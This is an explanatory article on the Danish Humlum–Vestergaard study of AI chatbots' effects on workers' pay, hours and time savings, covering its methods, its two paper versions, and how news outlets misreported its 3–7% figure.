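# The effect of AI chatbots on working hours and pay: the Danish study and the evidence around it

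## The Danish study and how it was reported

AI chatbots are programs, such as ChatGPT, that answer typed requests in ordinary language. In spring 2025 the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard published a working paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, on whether chatbots had changed the hours or pay of people who use them at work. They linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers to official pay records and found no significant effect on either in any of the 11 occupations they covered. Users said that chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time. One news report misread the paper as saying that chatbots had raised pay by 3–7%. That figure is an estimate of how much of the time saved reached workers as pay.

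A pay rise of 3–7% is much larger than 3–7% of the value of the time a worker saves. For a worker on 40,000 kroner a month, saving 3% of her time is worth 1,200 kroner at her rate of pay. If 3–7% of that reaches her, she gets an extra 36 to 84 kroner a month. A 3–7% pay rise would give her an extra 1,200 to 2,800 kroner, over thirty times as much. Humlum and Vestergaard advise some caution about their estimate that 3–7% of the value of saved time reaches workers, because they based it on workers' own answers about their pay. The pay records could not pick up an amount that small.

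### The occupations and the surveys

Humlum teaches at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, and Vestergaard was a doctoral student at the University of Copenhagen when the paper appeared. They worked with Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, which holds the pay records and could send out the surveys.

The 11 occupations are teaching, journalism, legal work, software development, IT support, office clerical work, accounting, financial advice, marketing, HR and customer support. To qualify, an occupation needed at least one task in which a chatbot can save time. The researchers assessed this using O*NET, an American catalogue of what each job involves, and a rating of the tasks in that catalogue that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. The occupation also had to match a clear set of international job codes and employ enough people for statistical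 analysis.

An occupation needed only one task to qualify, so the group includes teachers as well as software developers. Still, the selection leans towards jobs where one would expect an effect to appear early, so finding none there is more informative than finding none among bus drivers would be. The 11 occupations account for about 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark, according to the revised paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026).

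The surveys went out in November and December of 2023 and again a year later. Each time, Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 workers through the digital mailbox that every Dane has. It chose workplaces at random and, at all but the very largest, invited everyone who did the relevant job. This later let the authors compare whole workplaces as well as individuals. The first round covered only ChatGPT. The second covered all chatbots, including those employers had set up themselves, and what employers were doing to promote them.

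Both versions of the paper report about 25,000 complete answers per round, and 7,000 workplaces. The response table in the 2026 version lists 25,241 complete answers for 2024 but only about 21,000 for 2023 (18,109 from the main survey and 2,561 from people who got only a follow-up). The discrepancy matters little because nearly all the results come from the 2024 round.

The response rate matters more, because about 22% of the people invited in 2024 completed the survey, and they may differ from those who did not. To test this, the researchers randomly varied the prize offered for taking part, from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. Bigger prizes drew in two or three more people per hundred, and the groups offered them gave almost the same answers about chatbot use as the rest. That is reassuring, but the test does not cover people whom no prize would have persuaded to respond. Respondents were also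 about three years older, on average, than the people invited.

### Why Denmark

Denmark was a good place to study the question partly because its workers took up chatbots early, at rates comparable to those in the United States. By late 2024, 64% of the respondents had used one for work at least once. Humlum and Vestergaard call all of these workers adopters, whether they used chatbots daily or tried one twice and stopped.

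Pay and hours were also free to change. Danish employers can hire and fire at low cost, again much as in the United States, and most workers in the sample negotiate with their employer every year. Collective agreements cover about 81% of Danish employees, but in most of the 11 occupations they leave much of the actual pay to the firm and the worker. Teachers are the exception, as about 96% of those under an agreement have centrally set pay, while software developers have practically no central pay setting. If rigid pay scales explained the result, pay should have changed for developers but not for teachers, and Humlum and Vestergaard found no systematic difference between the two.

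Denmark had records that few other countries could have offered. Its tax authorities have collected every employee's earnings, hours and occupation each month since 2008. Economists call such official records register data. Statistics Denmark had drawn the survey sample from these same registers, by social security number with the identities removed, so the researchers could link nearly every answer to that person's pay before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Most earlier research on chatbots at work had measured how fast people completed tasks and had no pay data.

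### What "no significant impact" means

Monthly earnings are the hourly wage multiplied by the hours worked, so they can stay the same even when wages and hours change. Someone who works 150 hours a month at 200 kroner an hour earns 30,000 kroner. If her hours fall to 120 and her wage rises to 250 kroner, she still earns 30,000. A study that measured only earnings would miss both changes, so Humlum and Vestergaard estimated effects on earnings, hours and hourly wages separately. All three estimates were about zero.

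Recorded hours, the working hours in the register data, can differ from the time a person spends on tasks. If an accountant on a 37-hour week finishes a report an hour early and spends that hour on e-mail or coffee, the records still show 37 hours. So chatbots could save time within the working day even if recorded hours don't change.

A null result is an estimate that cannot be distinguished from zero. Some null results rule out much more than others. Getting six heads in ten coin tosses is a null result because a fair coin often does that, but a badly loaded coin could do it too. Getting 5,010 heads in 10,000 tosses is also a null result, but it rules out a badly loaded coin.

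A confidence interval is the range of values compatible with the data at a stated confidence level, usually 95%. For the ten coin tosses, it runs from about 30% heads to over 80%; for the 10,000, it runs from about 49% to 51%. Suppose the estimated effect of chatbots on earnings is +0.1%, with an interval from −0.7% to +0.9% (these numbers are invented). Chatbots may then have slightly lowered or raised their users' earnings, but a 3% rise is not compatible with the data.

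"No significant impact" means that the confidence interval includes zero. It doesn't mean that the true effect is zero, which no survey can establish. For the average adopter in the Danish data, the difference is small, because the 2025 version rules out effects above 1%, or 400 kroner on a monthly salary of 40,000. For a single occupation it is much larger, because the intervals generally exclude only changes above about 6%, or 2,400 kroner on the same salary. If chatbots had raised journalists' pay by 4%, Humlum and Vestergaard could easily have missed it. The 2025 abstract puts "in any occupation" and the 1% limit in one sentence, so a reader may well think the limit holds for each occupation, when it holds only for the average across all of them.

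### Two versions of the paper

The Danish study is a working paper, a draft that economists circulate for comment, and revisions to such drafts are normal. Its title, data and headline figure have changed since the first version.

| | April–May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* | *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* |
| Pay data up to | June 2024 | December 2024 |
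| Average effects ruled out | above 1% | above 2% |
| Emphasis | pay and hours have barely moved, against forecasts of imminent upheaval | work is changing inside firms before it shows in pay or hours |

The economics blog Marginal Revolution posted the abstract in April 2025 under the title *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute has a version dated 9 May, and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organisation that issues many such drafts, released it that month as working paper 33777. There seems to have been an intermediate version too, because the institute's web page for the paper keeps the old title but has an abstract with the 2% limit.

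The limit doubled, although six more months of data would normally tighten it. The estimates still centre on zero, so the increase does not suggest that a pay effect had begun to appear. A change in the calculation is the more likely reason. In the revision, the authors estimate 2023 and 2024 separately instead of pooling the whole period. They also compare adopters with a smaller group, made up of workers who had not used chatbots and whose employers did not encourage it. Both changes reduce the amount of data behind each estimate.

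The change of emphasis comes partly from new evidence and partly from interpretation. The new evidence, from the register data, is that adopters changed occupation more often than comparable workers. The finding that workers had taken on new tasks because of chatbots was already in the 2025 version, but was less prominent. The idea that work is reorganised first and pay follows later is a conjecture about the future. Pay lines that stay flat for two years fit it no better than they fit the simpler reading that chatbots had done little for pay. The 3–7% figure no longer appears in the account of the results, and is also absent from the publisher's plain-language summary, RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*.

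NBER replaced the original text with the revision under the same paper number. Its page now lists the work as Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, which combines the old year with the new title. Anyone who follows a link in a news story from May 2025 will therefore find an abstract that the journalist never saw, with a different limit from the original.

### How the 3–7% became a pay rise

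Fortune covered the paper on 18 May 2025 in *Study looking at AI chatbots in 7,000 workplaces finds 'no significant impact'* (Ivanova, 2025). Ivanova interviewed Humlum and correctly reported that workers received 3–7% of their productivity gains as higher pay. But the sentence is easy to misread because it puts "3% of their time" right beside "3%-7% of their productivity gains", and a hurried reader who misses the last few words could think that pay rose by 3–7%.

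That apparently happened a day later at Tech.co, a technology news site. Citing the Fortune article, Rowe (2025) wrote in *Study: AI Chatbots Have "No Significant Impact" on Hours or Pay* that "employees saw between 3% and 7% increases in pay thanks to chatbot use". The claim also appears in the line under the headline and in a section heading. Fortune had updated its story less than two hours before Rowe's appeared, without noting what had changed, so Rowe may have worked from an earlier wording.

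Tech.co reported no significant impact on pay in its headline but a pay rise of 3–7% in the line beneath. The second claim is wrong, because a rise of that size exceeds the 1% limit in the study's abstract. The copy online in August 2026 still included the claim and had no correction notice. Fortune's page has no correction notice either, but its wording did not need one.

Other outlets got the figure right. The Decoder's *Chatbots like ChatGPT have not led to significant changes in wages* reports that only 3 to 7 percent of the time saved showed up as higher wages, and it warns that the time savings are workers' own estimates, since nobody timed the tasks. TechRadar's *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time* correctly reports that time savings rarely turn into higher earnings, but the headline's claim that AI isn't saving time conflicts with the 2.8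 percent saving that users reported and the article itself cites.

A more common mistake than the one about the pay rise was to report "no significant impact" as "no impact". In late April 2025 the technology site The Register wrote of almost no wage or labour impact so far, which is fair. Slashdot relayed that report under the headline *Gen AI Is Not Replacing Jobs Or Hurting Wages At All*, but the intervals for single occupations cannot support "at all". The Register also said the finding called the huge spending on AI into question, and Rowe saw it as a hint that the AI bubble might collapse. Humlum and Vestergaard measured workers' earnings and hours, not the return on AI investment, and a firm can profit from a tool without paying its staff more.

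The Tech.co item was still circulating in August 2026, when it could be mistaken for new research. The study dates from spring 2025, and the pay data behind the news reports end in June 2024. Later articles do not always make these dates clear. A Dutch article on the technology site Dutchcowboys, written after June 2026, gives the 2.8% correctly and mentions no pay rise, but omits the year of the study.

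## What Danish pay records show about chatbot users

In the Danish data, people who use chatbots at work earn more than people of the same sex, age, experience and occupation who don't. The gap is about 9% for adopters whose employers encourage chatbot use and about 4% for other adopters. Humlum and Vestergaard's pay records show that the same people already earned more before ChatGPT came out, so the gap alone doesn't show that chatbots raise pay.

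### Linking survey answers to pay records

Statistics Denmark drew its 2024 sample from people whom the registers listed in one of the 11 occupations that June. Each invitation was tied to a person in the registers, so the researchers could link survey answers to pay histories. They were able to do this for 24,796 of the 25,241 people who completed the survey.

The analysis uses monthly records from January 2021 to December 2024. These cover the 23 months through November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and the 25 months after. The survey adds data on whether people have used a chatbot for work, how often, and whether their employer encourages it, none of which is in any register. The main analysis uses only the answers from late 2024, so it matches each person's four years of pay records to one set of answers.

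The survey and the registers record the same occupation for 87% of respondents. Humlum and Vestergaard attribute most of the mismatches to the registers, because employers seldom update the job code when someone changes jobs within the firm. Some people will also have changed jobs between June, when Statistics Denmark drew the sample, and November, when the survey went out.

### A comparison of four numbers

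Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences to separate any effect of chatbots from the advantage adopters already had. This method compares how two groups' outcomes changed after an event, so fixed differences between the groups cancel out. Four invented monthly salaries show how it works.

| | November 2022 | December 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 43,600 kroner | 45,780 kroner | 5% |
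| Non-adopters | 40,000 kroner | 42,000 kroner | 5% |

Adopters earn 9% more than non-adopters in December 2024, just as they did in November 2022, because both groups' pay has grown by 5%. The estimated effect of chatbots is the difference between the two growth rates, which is zero. Someone who had only the December 2024 figures might credit the chatbots for the 9% gap. If chatbots had raised adopters' pay by 3%, adopters would be earning 47,153 kroner in December 2024, and the gap would have grown from 9% to 12%.

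The gap in kroner widened from 3,600 to 3,780, but only because a 5% raise adds more money to a larger salary. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore use the logarithm of earnings, which treats equal percentage raises as equal changes.

All of this assumes that without chatbots the two groups' pay would have grown at the same rate. Nobody can observe that, so the nearest available check is whether their pay grew at the same rate during the 23 months before chatbots arrived.

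### The monthly and the pooled equation

The real analysis uses all 48 months and takes account of differences in age, sex, experience and occupation. In slightly shortened notation, the monthly equation is:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜXᵢ + βₜAᵢ + εᵢₜ

- **Yᵢₜ** is the outcome for worker i in month t, for example the logarithm of her earnings.
- **αᵢ** is the individual fixed effect, a separate constant for every person. It absorbs whatever about her stays the same over the four years, such as talent or a good degree, whether or not anyone has measured it.
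- **Xᵢ** stands for her occupation in the survey and her sex, age and potential experience in 2022. The weights **λₜ** can differ from month to month. Young people's pay usually rises faster than older people's, and these weights keep the equation from crediting that to chatbots. They also ensure that it compares teachers with teachers and developers with developers.
- **Aᵢ** is 1 if she is an adopter and 0 if she is not.
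- **βₜ** is the result of interest: how far adopters have pulled ahead of comparable non-adopters by month t, counting from November 2022. For November 2022 itself, the researchers set it to zero.
- **εᵢₜ** is everything else that moved her pay that month, such as a bonus or a spell of unpaid leave.

A βₜ of 0.01 for December 2024 would mean that adopters' pay had grown about 1% more than that of comparable non-adopters since ChatGPT came out. Values for the months before November 2022 provide a check on the assumption. If adopters' pay had already been growing faster, those values would rise towards zero.

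Monthly estimates are noisy, so Humlum and Vestergaard also estimate one effect for each year. This is the pooled equation:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜXᵢ + δ·t·Aᵢ + β₂₀₂₃·Aᵢ·D₂₀₂₃ + β₂₀₂₄·Aᵢ·D₂₀₂₄ + εᵢₜ

D₂₀₂₃ is 1 from December 2022 to December 2023 and 0 in all other months, and D₂₀₂₄ is 1 in the months of 2024 and 0 in all others. β₂₀₂₃ and β₂₀₂₄ are the average effects in those two periods. The new term, δ·t·Aᵢ, is the adopter-specific trend, where t counts the months and δ is adopters' extra growth per month throughout the data. Adopters' pay was already growing slightly faster before chatbots existed, and without this term the equation would count that faster growth as an effect of chatbots if it continued.

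In both equations, the researchers also account for the fact that colleagues' pay tends to move together. If a firm gives everyone a bonus, for example, treating ten of its employees as independent observations would make the confidence intervals too narrow.

### What happened to pay and hours

In the 2026 version, Humlum and Vestergaard separately compare two groups of adopters, those who were encouraged at work and those who were not, to non-adopters who were not encouraged. The earnings gap between each group and the non-adopters shows no clear change after November 2022. The pooled estimates are close to zero.

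The monthly estimates rule out changes above 3%, and the pooled estimates rule out changes above 2%. On a monthly salary of 40,000 kroner, those limits are 1,200 and 800 kroner. The result is the same for hourly wages, recorded hours among people in work, and the chance of having a job. The employment check matters because the pay estimate uses the logarithm of earnings, which is undefined at zero, so it excludes anyone with no earnings that month.

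These limits are tight given how much individual pay varies. Even among similar workers, changes in earnings between November 2022 and December 2024 have a standard deviation of nearly 30 percentage points. People get promoted, go part-time or take parental leave. A 2% effect can't be detected in any one person's pay, only in an average over thousands of people.

This is also why the results for single occupations are much weaker. The 2024 survey reached 6,440 people whom the registers list as teachers. If half of them were adopters, noise of that size would give a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. For the 325 people listed as journalists, the same calculation gives over 6 points. Most of the estimates for single occupations are near zero, but Humlum and Vestergaard advise caution in reading them. Their charts of results by occupation leave out journalists, the smallest of the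 11 groups.

An average over all adopters could also hide an effect on the people who really use the tools. A little under half of adopters used a chatbot less than once a week. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore repeated the comparison for several narrower groups:

- people who used chatbots every day;
- early adopters, who were already using ChatGPT when the 2023 survey went out;
- people who said that chatbots saved them more than an hour on each day of use;
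- people who reported better or more creative work, or new tasks because of AI;
- people whose employers offered encouragement, training and a company chatbot together.

None of these groups had pulled ahead in pay. The result for daily users is the most informative, because light use is unlikely to explain it. The group who saved an hour may include people who saved little time overall, such as someone who saved 70 minutes once a month, because the hour refers only to days on which they used a chatbot.

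### Computers and pencils

Economists have had a similar argument about computers. In a 1993 article on the American labour market of the 1980s, Alan Krueger found that people who used a computer at work earned more than otherwise similar people who did not. In 1997 John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke found a similar premium for people who used pencils. Employers probably don't pay extra for the ability to use a pencil. More likely, pencils were common in jobs that paid well for other reasons, or among people who would have earned more anyway. The same could be true of computers, in which case the premium Krueger found was not a reward for being able to use them.

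The pencil comparison shows that a pay gap between users and non-users at one moment is poor evidence of an effect, since a tool that surely has none produces the same gap. It does not prove that computers had no effect on pay. Better evidence requires knowing what the users earned before they had the tool. Humlum and Vestergaard could look up what the chatbot users of 2024 had earned in 2021. They found that the users' pay premium is real but reflects who takes up the tool, and they compare this finding to the earlier dispute over computers.

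### Changes of occupation

Adopters have changed occupation more often than comparable non-adopters since chatbots arrived, the one outcome in the registers that did change. Humlum and Vestergaard measure this by taking the occupation each person held in December 2024 and calculating how many hours she worked in it in each earlier month, as a share of a full-time job. To illustrate with invented counts, suppose there are 100 adopters and 100 non-adopters, all full-time, and that 76 of the adopters and 80 of the non-adopters were already in their December 2024 occupation in November 2022. Then 24 adopters and 20 non-adopters have moved in since, a difference of 4% of a full-time job per person. The researchers found a difference of about that size for December 2024.

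The link is strongest among IT support staff and, less clearly, office clerks. Neither job requires a particular degree, and people in both can often choose their own tools. The link does not appear among teachers or accountants, who need years of training before they start. There is little sign of it among financial advisers and customer support staff, who usually work in systems their employer has set up. The pattern fits the idea that a chatbot can supply some of the knowledge a newcomer lacks. In Humlum and Vestergaard's pooled estimates, the link rises from 1.3% of a full-time job for adopters in general to about 4% for daily users, while employers' policies make little difference.

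Between November 2022 and December 2024, the earnings of adopters who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers who had a job in both months. These adopters tended to move into better-paid occupations, which accounts for about 3 of the 12 points, and into occupations where chatbots are more useful.

This comparison is between adopters who switched jobs and Danish workers in general, most of whom presumably stayed where they were, so it can't show that chatbots helped people into better jobs. People often change jobs because the new one pays more, with or without a chatbot. The comparison also doesn't adjust for age. If someone had a part-time job as a student in 2022 and a full-time one in 2024, their earnings would have grown enormously. A fairer test would compare adopters who switched jobs with non-adopters who did.

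Causation could also run the other way, from changing occupation to using a chatbot. A clerk who has just moved to the IT helpdesk has a lot to look up, and may start using a chatbot for that reason. Humlum and Vestergaard accept this possibility, and they assume this direction in their own theoretical model. They found that adopters were no quicker to move into their present occupations before November 2022, which counts against the idea that adopters are simply people who change jobs often. This finding is still consistent with the clerk example, because someone who moved to the helpdesk in 2021 was no longer a newcomer by the time chatbots were widespread, so one would expect the link to appear only among recent movers.

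The switchers are too few to affect the average much. Even if chatbots had caused the extra moves, and the moves had caused the whole 12 points, adopters' average earnings would be up by 4% of 12%, or about 0.5%, which is well within the 2% limit.

Humlum and Vestergaard find the result reassuring because it shows that their method can detect a change when there is one. That is fair for changes of a similar size, but the result provides little evidence on whether the method would detect a 1% change in pay.

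### Weak points in the comparison

Humlum and Vestergaard raise most of the objections to their design themselves. The most obvious is that people choose whether to use a chatbot. The individual fixed effects account for permanent differences between people, such as the possibility that adopters are more able, but not for differences that change over time. If people on their way to promotion were keener to try new tools, the estimates would be too high. The 2025 version of the paper gives two more examples. People going through a difficult period may struggle to take up a new tool, which would make adopters look better by comparison. People who expect to do well anyway may see no need for one, which would make adopters look worse.

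Because workers may choose for themselves whether to use chatbots, the researchers also compared everyone whose employer encouraged chatbots with everyone else. An employee normally has little say in that policy, and encouragement raised the share of adopters by 36 percentage points among otherwise similar workers. The researchers again found no change in earnings or hours.

This comparison is less open to self-selection, but it is also less sensitive. If using a chatbot raised pay by 3%, the encouraged group's average pay would rise by only 36% of that, or about 1.1%, because many of its members would have used one anyway and some still don't use one. The comparison also assumes that firms which encourage chatbots would otherwise have handled pay as other firms did. These firms are slightly younger, more productive and more often private, but such characteristics explain only 1.3% of the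 variation in encouragement within an occupation.

#### The trend that was already there

Adopters' pay was already growing slightly faster than non-adopters' before ChatGPT came out. The monthly estimates don't correct for this difference, so they are a little too high. The difference could therefore have hidden a small pay cut, but not a pay rise.

The pooled estimates subtract the drift, but this can also remove part of a real effect. Any effect of chatbots would probably build up gradually, and a gradual effect looks much like a trend. Suppose chatbots had raised adopters' pay in a straight line, from zero in November 2022 to 4% in December 2024. The average effect over 2024 would be 3.1%, but the pooled equation would estimate only 1.9%, because the trend term would absorb the rest.

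Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that the trend term removes part of the effect on changes of occupation, where the monthly figure reached about 4% of a full-time job but the pooled figure was 1.3%. The same must hold for pay, which they estimate with the same equation. For an effect that grows slowly, the 3% limit from the monthly estimates is therefore safer to use than the 2% in the abstract.

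#### Unknown starting dates

The survey had no question about when people first used a chatbot. Someone who first tried one in October 2024 therefore counts as an adopter for all of 2023, when a chatbot could not have affected her pay. This pulls the estimates towards zero, especially for 2023. In the 2023 survey about 40% of workers had used ChatGPT for work, and a year later 64% had used some chatbot. If those figures were fully comparable, about five in eight of the adopters in the later survey would have started by the end of 2023. A 3% effect on actual users would then have looked like 1.9%.

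The actual dilution was probably smaller, because the 2023 survey left out other chatbots. The dilution had disappeared by the end of 2024, when every adopter had started, although some had been using the tools for only a few weeks. The result for early adopters best answers this objection, because they had all started at least a year before the pay data end. Humlum and Vestergaard add that exact start dates would not settle the matter, because most people increase their use gradually and so have no clear before and after to compare.

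#### People who had already left

Everyone in the 2024 sample worked in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024. The survey can therefore capture people who moved into these occupations but not people whom chatbots pushed out, such as a copywriter who lost her job to one in 2023 and now works in a shop. The null result on pay and hours applies to people who were still in these jobs about a year and a half after ChatGPT came out, and the worst-affected workers, if there were any, would be missing. To cover this gap, the researchers also used the registers in their analysis of employers to follow everyone who had worked at the surveyed workplaces before November 2022, including those who later left.

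#### Changes between the versions

The null result held when the researchers changed their set-up, which makes it more convincing. In 2025 they compared adopters with all non-adopters, and they used one constant for adopters as a group instead of one for each person. Adopters started about 7% ahead, and the monthly estimates ruled out changes above 2%.

Switching to individual constants affects the estimates of change only because people enter and leave work, which alters each group's make-up from month to month. If everyone had earnings in every month, both approaches would give exactly the same estimates.

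The new comparison group in the 2026 version has a clearer advantage because it leaves out non-adopters whose colleagues all use chatbots, who may feel the effects indirectly. But the group is smaller, which widens the confidence intervals, and its members work for different kinds of employer than the encouraged adopters do. Neither choice of comparison group is clearly right, and the estimates stayed near zero under both.

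### The missing intercept

The comparisons so far measure whether adopters did better or worse than non-adopters, so they cannot show whether chatbots changed the pay of both groups. If chatbots made office work cheaper and lowered everyone's pay by 2%, adopters in the four-number example would earn 44,864 kroner in December 2024 instead of 45,780, and non-adopters would earn 41,160 instead of 42,000. The gap would still be 9%, and the estimated effect would still be zero. Economists call such a shared effect the missing intercept.

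Humlum and Vestergaard argue that the effect on non-adopters must be small, because adopters can affect them only through the market. If chatbots made adopters much more productive, their firms would sell more at lower prices. Other firms would have to cut their own prices, which would reduce the value of what their staff produce and so lower their staff's pay. But then adopters' own pay, or the number of people their firms employ, should have changed as well. If neither has, they reason, there is no effect to spread to non-adopters.

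They put this into a formula. With simplified symbols, the percentage change in non-adopters' pay at firms that do not encourage chatbots is:

w = −(1/σ)·(A₀·g − E·n) + (1/σ − 1/η)·[(1 − E)·A₀·g + E·A₁·h]

Here g is the effect of chatbots on adopters' pay at firms that do not encourage their use, and h is the effect at firms that do. E is the share of firms that encourage chatbot use, and n is how much faster employment grew at those firms than at others. A₀ and A₁ are the shares of workers who use chatbots at non-encouraging and encouraging firms, respectively. σ is how readily customers switch between firms in the same trade when prices differ, and η is how much more they buy when the whole trade becomes cheaper.

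The term with −(1/σ) is the price cut a firm must make to sell its extra output. The part in square brackets is the growth in the whole industry's output, which lowers prices for all firms.

The core of the argument is that if g, h and n are all zero, w is zero, whatever the other numbers are. But the estimates have margins of error, so a less favourable case is also useful. In this case, both pay effects are 2%, the edge of what the pooled estimates allow, and employment at encouraging firms falls 2% behind. The other values are E = 0.43, A₀ = 0.47 and A₁ = 0.83, which are close to the survey's figures, and σ = 4 and η = 1, which are assumptions.

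The round brackets come to 0.94% + 0.86% = 1.80%, and a quarter of that is 0.45%. The square brackets come to 1.25%, which multiplied by −0.75 gives −0.94%. Together, the two terms imply that non-adopters' pay would fall by about 1.4%, or 560 kroner on a salary of 40,000. If customers responded half as much to lower prices across the trade (η = 0.5), the fall would be 2.6%.

All three estimates are unlikely to be off by that much in the unhelpful direction. The central estimates imply a missing intercept of zero, but the margins of error are wide enough to include one that people would notice.

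The formula also depends on assumptions that may not hold:

- **Pay shows productivity.** The model assumes that workers receive the full value of what they produce, so it infers from flat pay that adopters produce no more than before. Yet adopters say they save about 3% of their time. If they turn that time into extra work and their employers keep the proceeds, output in these occupations would be up by almost 2%, and the formula would count none of it.
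- **Chatbots only assist.** In the model a chatbot produces nothing unless a worker uses it. It cannot take over a job, so a firm cannot use one to replace a person.
- **Everyone finds work.** The model keeps total employment in the trade fixed. If one firm stops hiring, another takes on the people it would have hired. That leaves out the possibility that the whole occupation shrinks.
- **Firms react only to what they have adopted.** If employers everywhere stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon, encouraging and non-encouraging firms would look alike. Humlum and Vestergaard say themselves that this would bias their estimates towards zero.

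More recent Danish evidence casts some doubt on the assumptions about jobs, but not on the result for pay. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) found that firms which adopted AI in 2023 later hired fewer people than expected from their previous employment trends, while wages did not respond. The study covers AI of all kinds, so it does not directly contradict the findings on chatbots. But if firms adjust by hiring less, a survey of people who already have jobs is poorly suited to detecting the change.

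Humlum and Vestergaard also offer some evidence on the missing intercept without relying on the model. Non-adopters at encouraging workplaces fared no differently from non-adopters elsewhere, so chatbots do not seem to have affected people through their colleagues' use of them. Almost all non-adopters also said that chatbots had not changed their pay. The 11 occupations' share of all Danish hours and earnings stayed at about 20%.

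The steady share rules out a collapse in earnings, but it could hide a small fall. If earnings in these occupations had fallen by 2% and nothing else had changed, their share would have gone from 20% to 19.7%, which would be hard to tell from ordinary fluctuation. An effect shared by users and non-users could also be a gain. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, compared whole occupations and found that earnings rose in those most exposed to the technology. A comparison of users with non-users in the same occupation would miss this gain if both groups shared in it.

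## What workers say about the time they save

Pay records don't show how long a task took, so the figure of about 3% for time saved comes from workers' own estimates in late 2024. Users reported saving an average of 25 minutes on days when they used a chatbot, but most didn't use one every day. Humlum and Vestergaard put the saving at 2.8% of users' total working hours, or 62 minutes in Denmark's standard 37-hour week.

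### From answers to a percentage

Respondents said how often they used chatbots for work, and those who said chatbots saved them time picked one of three answers for how much they saved on a day of use. None of them gave a percentage. In the 2025 version of the paper, the researchers gave each answer a number.

| Answer | Number used |
|---|---|
| Saves less than 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Saves 15 minutes to an hour | 37.5 minutes |
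| Saves more than an hour | 90 minutes |
| Uses chatbots daily | every working day |
| Weekly | 1 working day in 5 |
| Monthly | 1 in about 22 |
| A few times | 1 in 65, or four times a year |

They then divided the minutes saved by the 480 in an eight-hour day. A clerk who uses a chatbot daily and picks the middle answer saves 37.5 minutes, or 7.8% of her time. If she uses it weekly, she saves a fifth of that, about 1.6%. Users who reported no saving presumably count as zero, because the average covers everyone who had ever used a chatbot for work.

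The 90 minutes is the least certain number in the table. About 16% of adopters said they saved more than an hour, which could mean 65 minutes or three hours. The overall figure of 25 minutes would rise to about 30 if this group saved two hours on average, and fall to about 20 if they saved barely more than an hour.

The eight-hour day matters less. It implies a 40-hour week, and dividing the same minutes by 37 hours would turn 2.8% into 3.0%.

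The 2026 version also gives 3.0%, but there it is the unweighted average of the results for the 11 occupations, so journalists count as much as teachers. Teachers and office clerks, who save relatively little, make up nearly half of the respondents. Weighting each occupation by its number of respondents would lower the average to roughly 2.5%, if the share of adopters were the same in every occupation.

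### Why the two averages don't multiply

The typical adopter uses a chatbot every third or fourth day, or one or two days in a working week. At 25 minutes per day of use, that saves 30 to 40 minutes a week, well short of an hour. The total reaches an hour because people who use chatbots often also tend to save more each time.

In an invented example, Anna uses a chatbot every working day and saves 37.5 minutes each time. Her colleague Bo uses one once a week and saves 7.5 minutes, or 1.5 minutes per working day. They therefore save an average of 19.5 minutes per person per working day. Averaged across the two of them, the saving is 22.5 minutes per day of use, and they use a chatbot on 60% of working days. Multiplying those two averages gives only 13.5 minutes, which is too low because Anna accounts for most of the days of use and saves more than the average on each.

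The general rule is:

E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

X is the share of a working day that a person saves when she uses a chatbot, Y is the share of her days on which she uses one, and E is the average over all users. The covariance, Cov(X, Y), measures how much X and Y rise and fall together. For Anna and Bo, it comes to 6 minutes, the difference between 13.5 and 19.5.

In the Danish data, adopters whose employers encourage chatbots save an average of 7.0% of the day when they use one, and they use one on 36.9% of days. Multiplying these figures gives a saving of 2.6% across all days. The total is higher, at 3.6%, because adopters who use chatbots more often also tend to save more on the days they use them. This covariance adds 1.0 percentage point. For other adopters, the product is 1.3% and the covariance adds 0.9 points, for a total of 2.2%. The covariance accounts for over a quarter of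 the saving in the first group and about two fifths in the second.

### From marketing to teaching

Savings range from 6.8% for marketing staff whose employers encourage chatbots to 0.6% for teachers whose schools don't. The table shows figures from the 2025 version for these two groups and some in between. The last column is based on a 37-hour week.

| Group | Saved on a day of use | Share of days used | Saved overall | Per week |
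|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, encouraged | 10.9% | 51.5% | 6.8% | 2 h 31 min |
| Software development, encouraged | 9.3% | 56.7% | 6.5% | 2 h 24 min |
| Office clerks, encouraged | 6.5% | 30.9% | 2.9% | 1 h 4 min |
| Accountants, not encouraged | 4.1% | 14.3% | 0.9% | 20 min |
| Teachers, not encouraged | 4.4% | 8.8% | 0.6% | 13 min |

How often workers use chatbots explains more of the spread in time saved than how much they save on each day of use. The marketing staff save about two and a half times as much time as the teachers on a day of use, but they use chatbots on nearly six times as many days. A teacher who spends most of the day in front of a class may have few occasions to use one.

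Adopters also reported spending an average of 2.2% of their working hours, or 49 minutes a week, using chatbots. By their account, those 49 minutes replaced about 111 minutes of work.

### What employers add

Chatbots spread through workplaces without much help from management. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers of the same occupation, sex, age and experience whose employers had taken different approaches to chatbots. Among workers whose employer did not encourage chatbots, provide one or offer training, 41% had used one for work and 7% did so daily. Where the employer did all three, the figures were 93% and 28%, but only about one worker in eight had such an employer.

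Encouragement matters more than training or a company chatbot, which is usually a version of ChatGPT with added data security. Among workers with encouragement alone, 76% have used a chatbot, against 69% with training alone and 57% with a company chatbot alone. The difference is sharper for daily use, which is 11 percentage points higher with encouragement alone but only one or two points higher with either of the others alone. Where chatbots are banned, adoption is roughly a third of what it is elsewhere.

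Encouragement also narrows the gap between men and women in whether they have ever used a chatbot. Without it, women are about 12 percentage points less likely than comparable men to have used one, and with it, about 5 points less likely. But encouragement without training may widen the gap in frequent use, according to the 2025 version.

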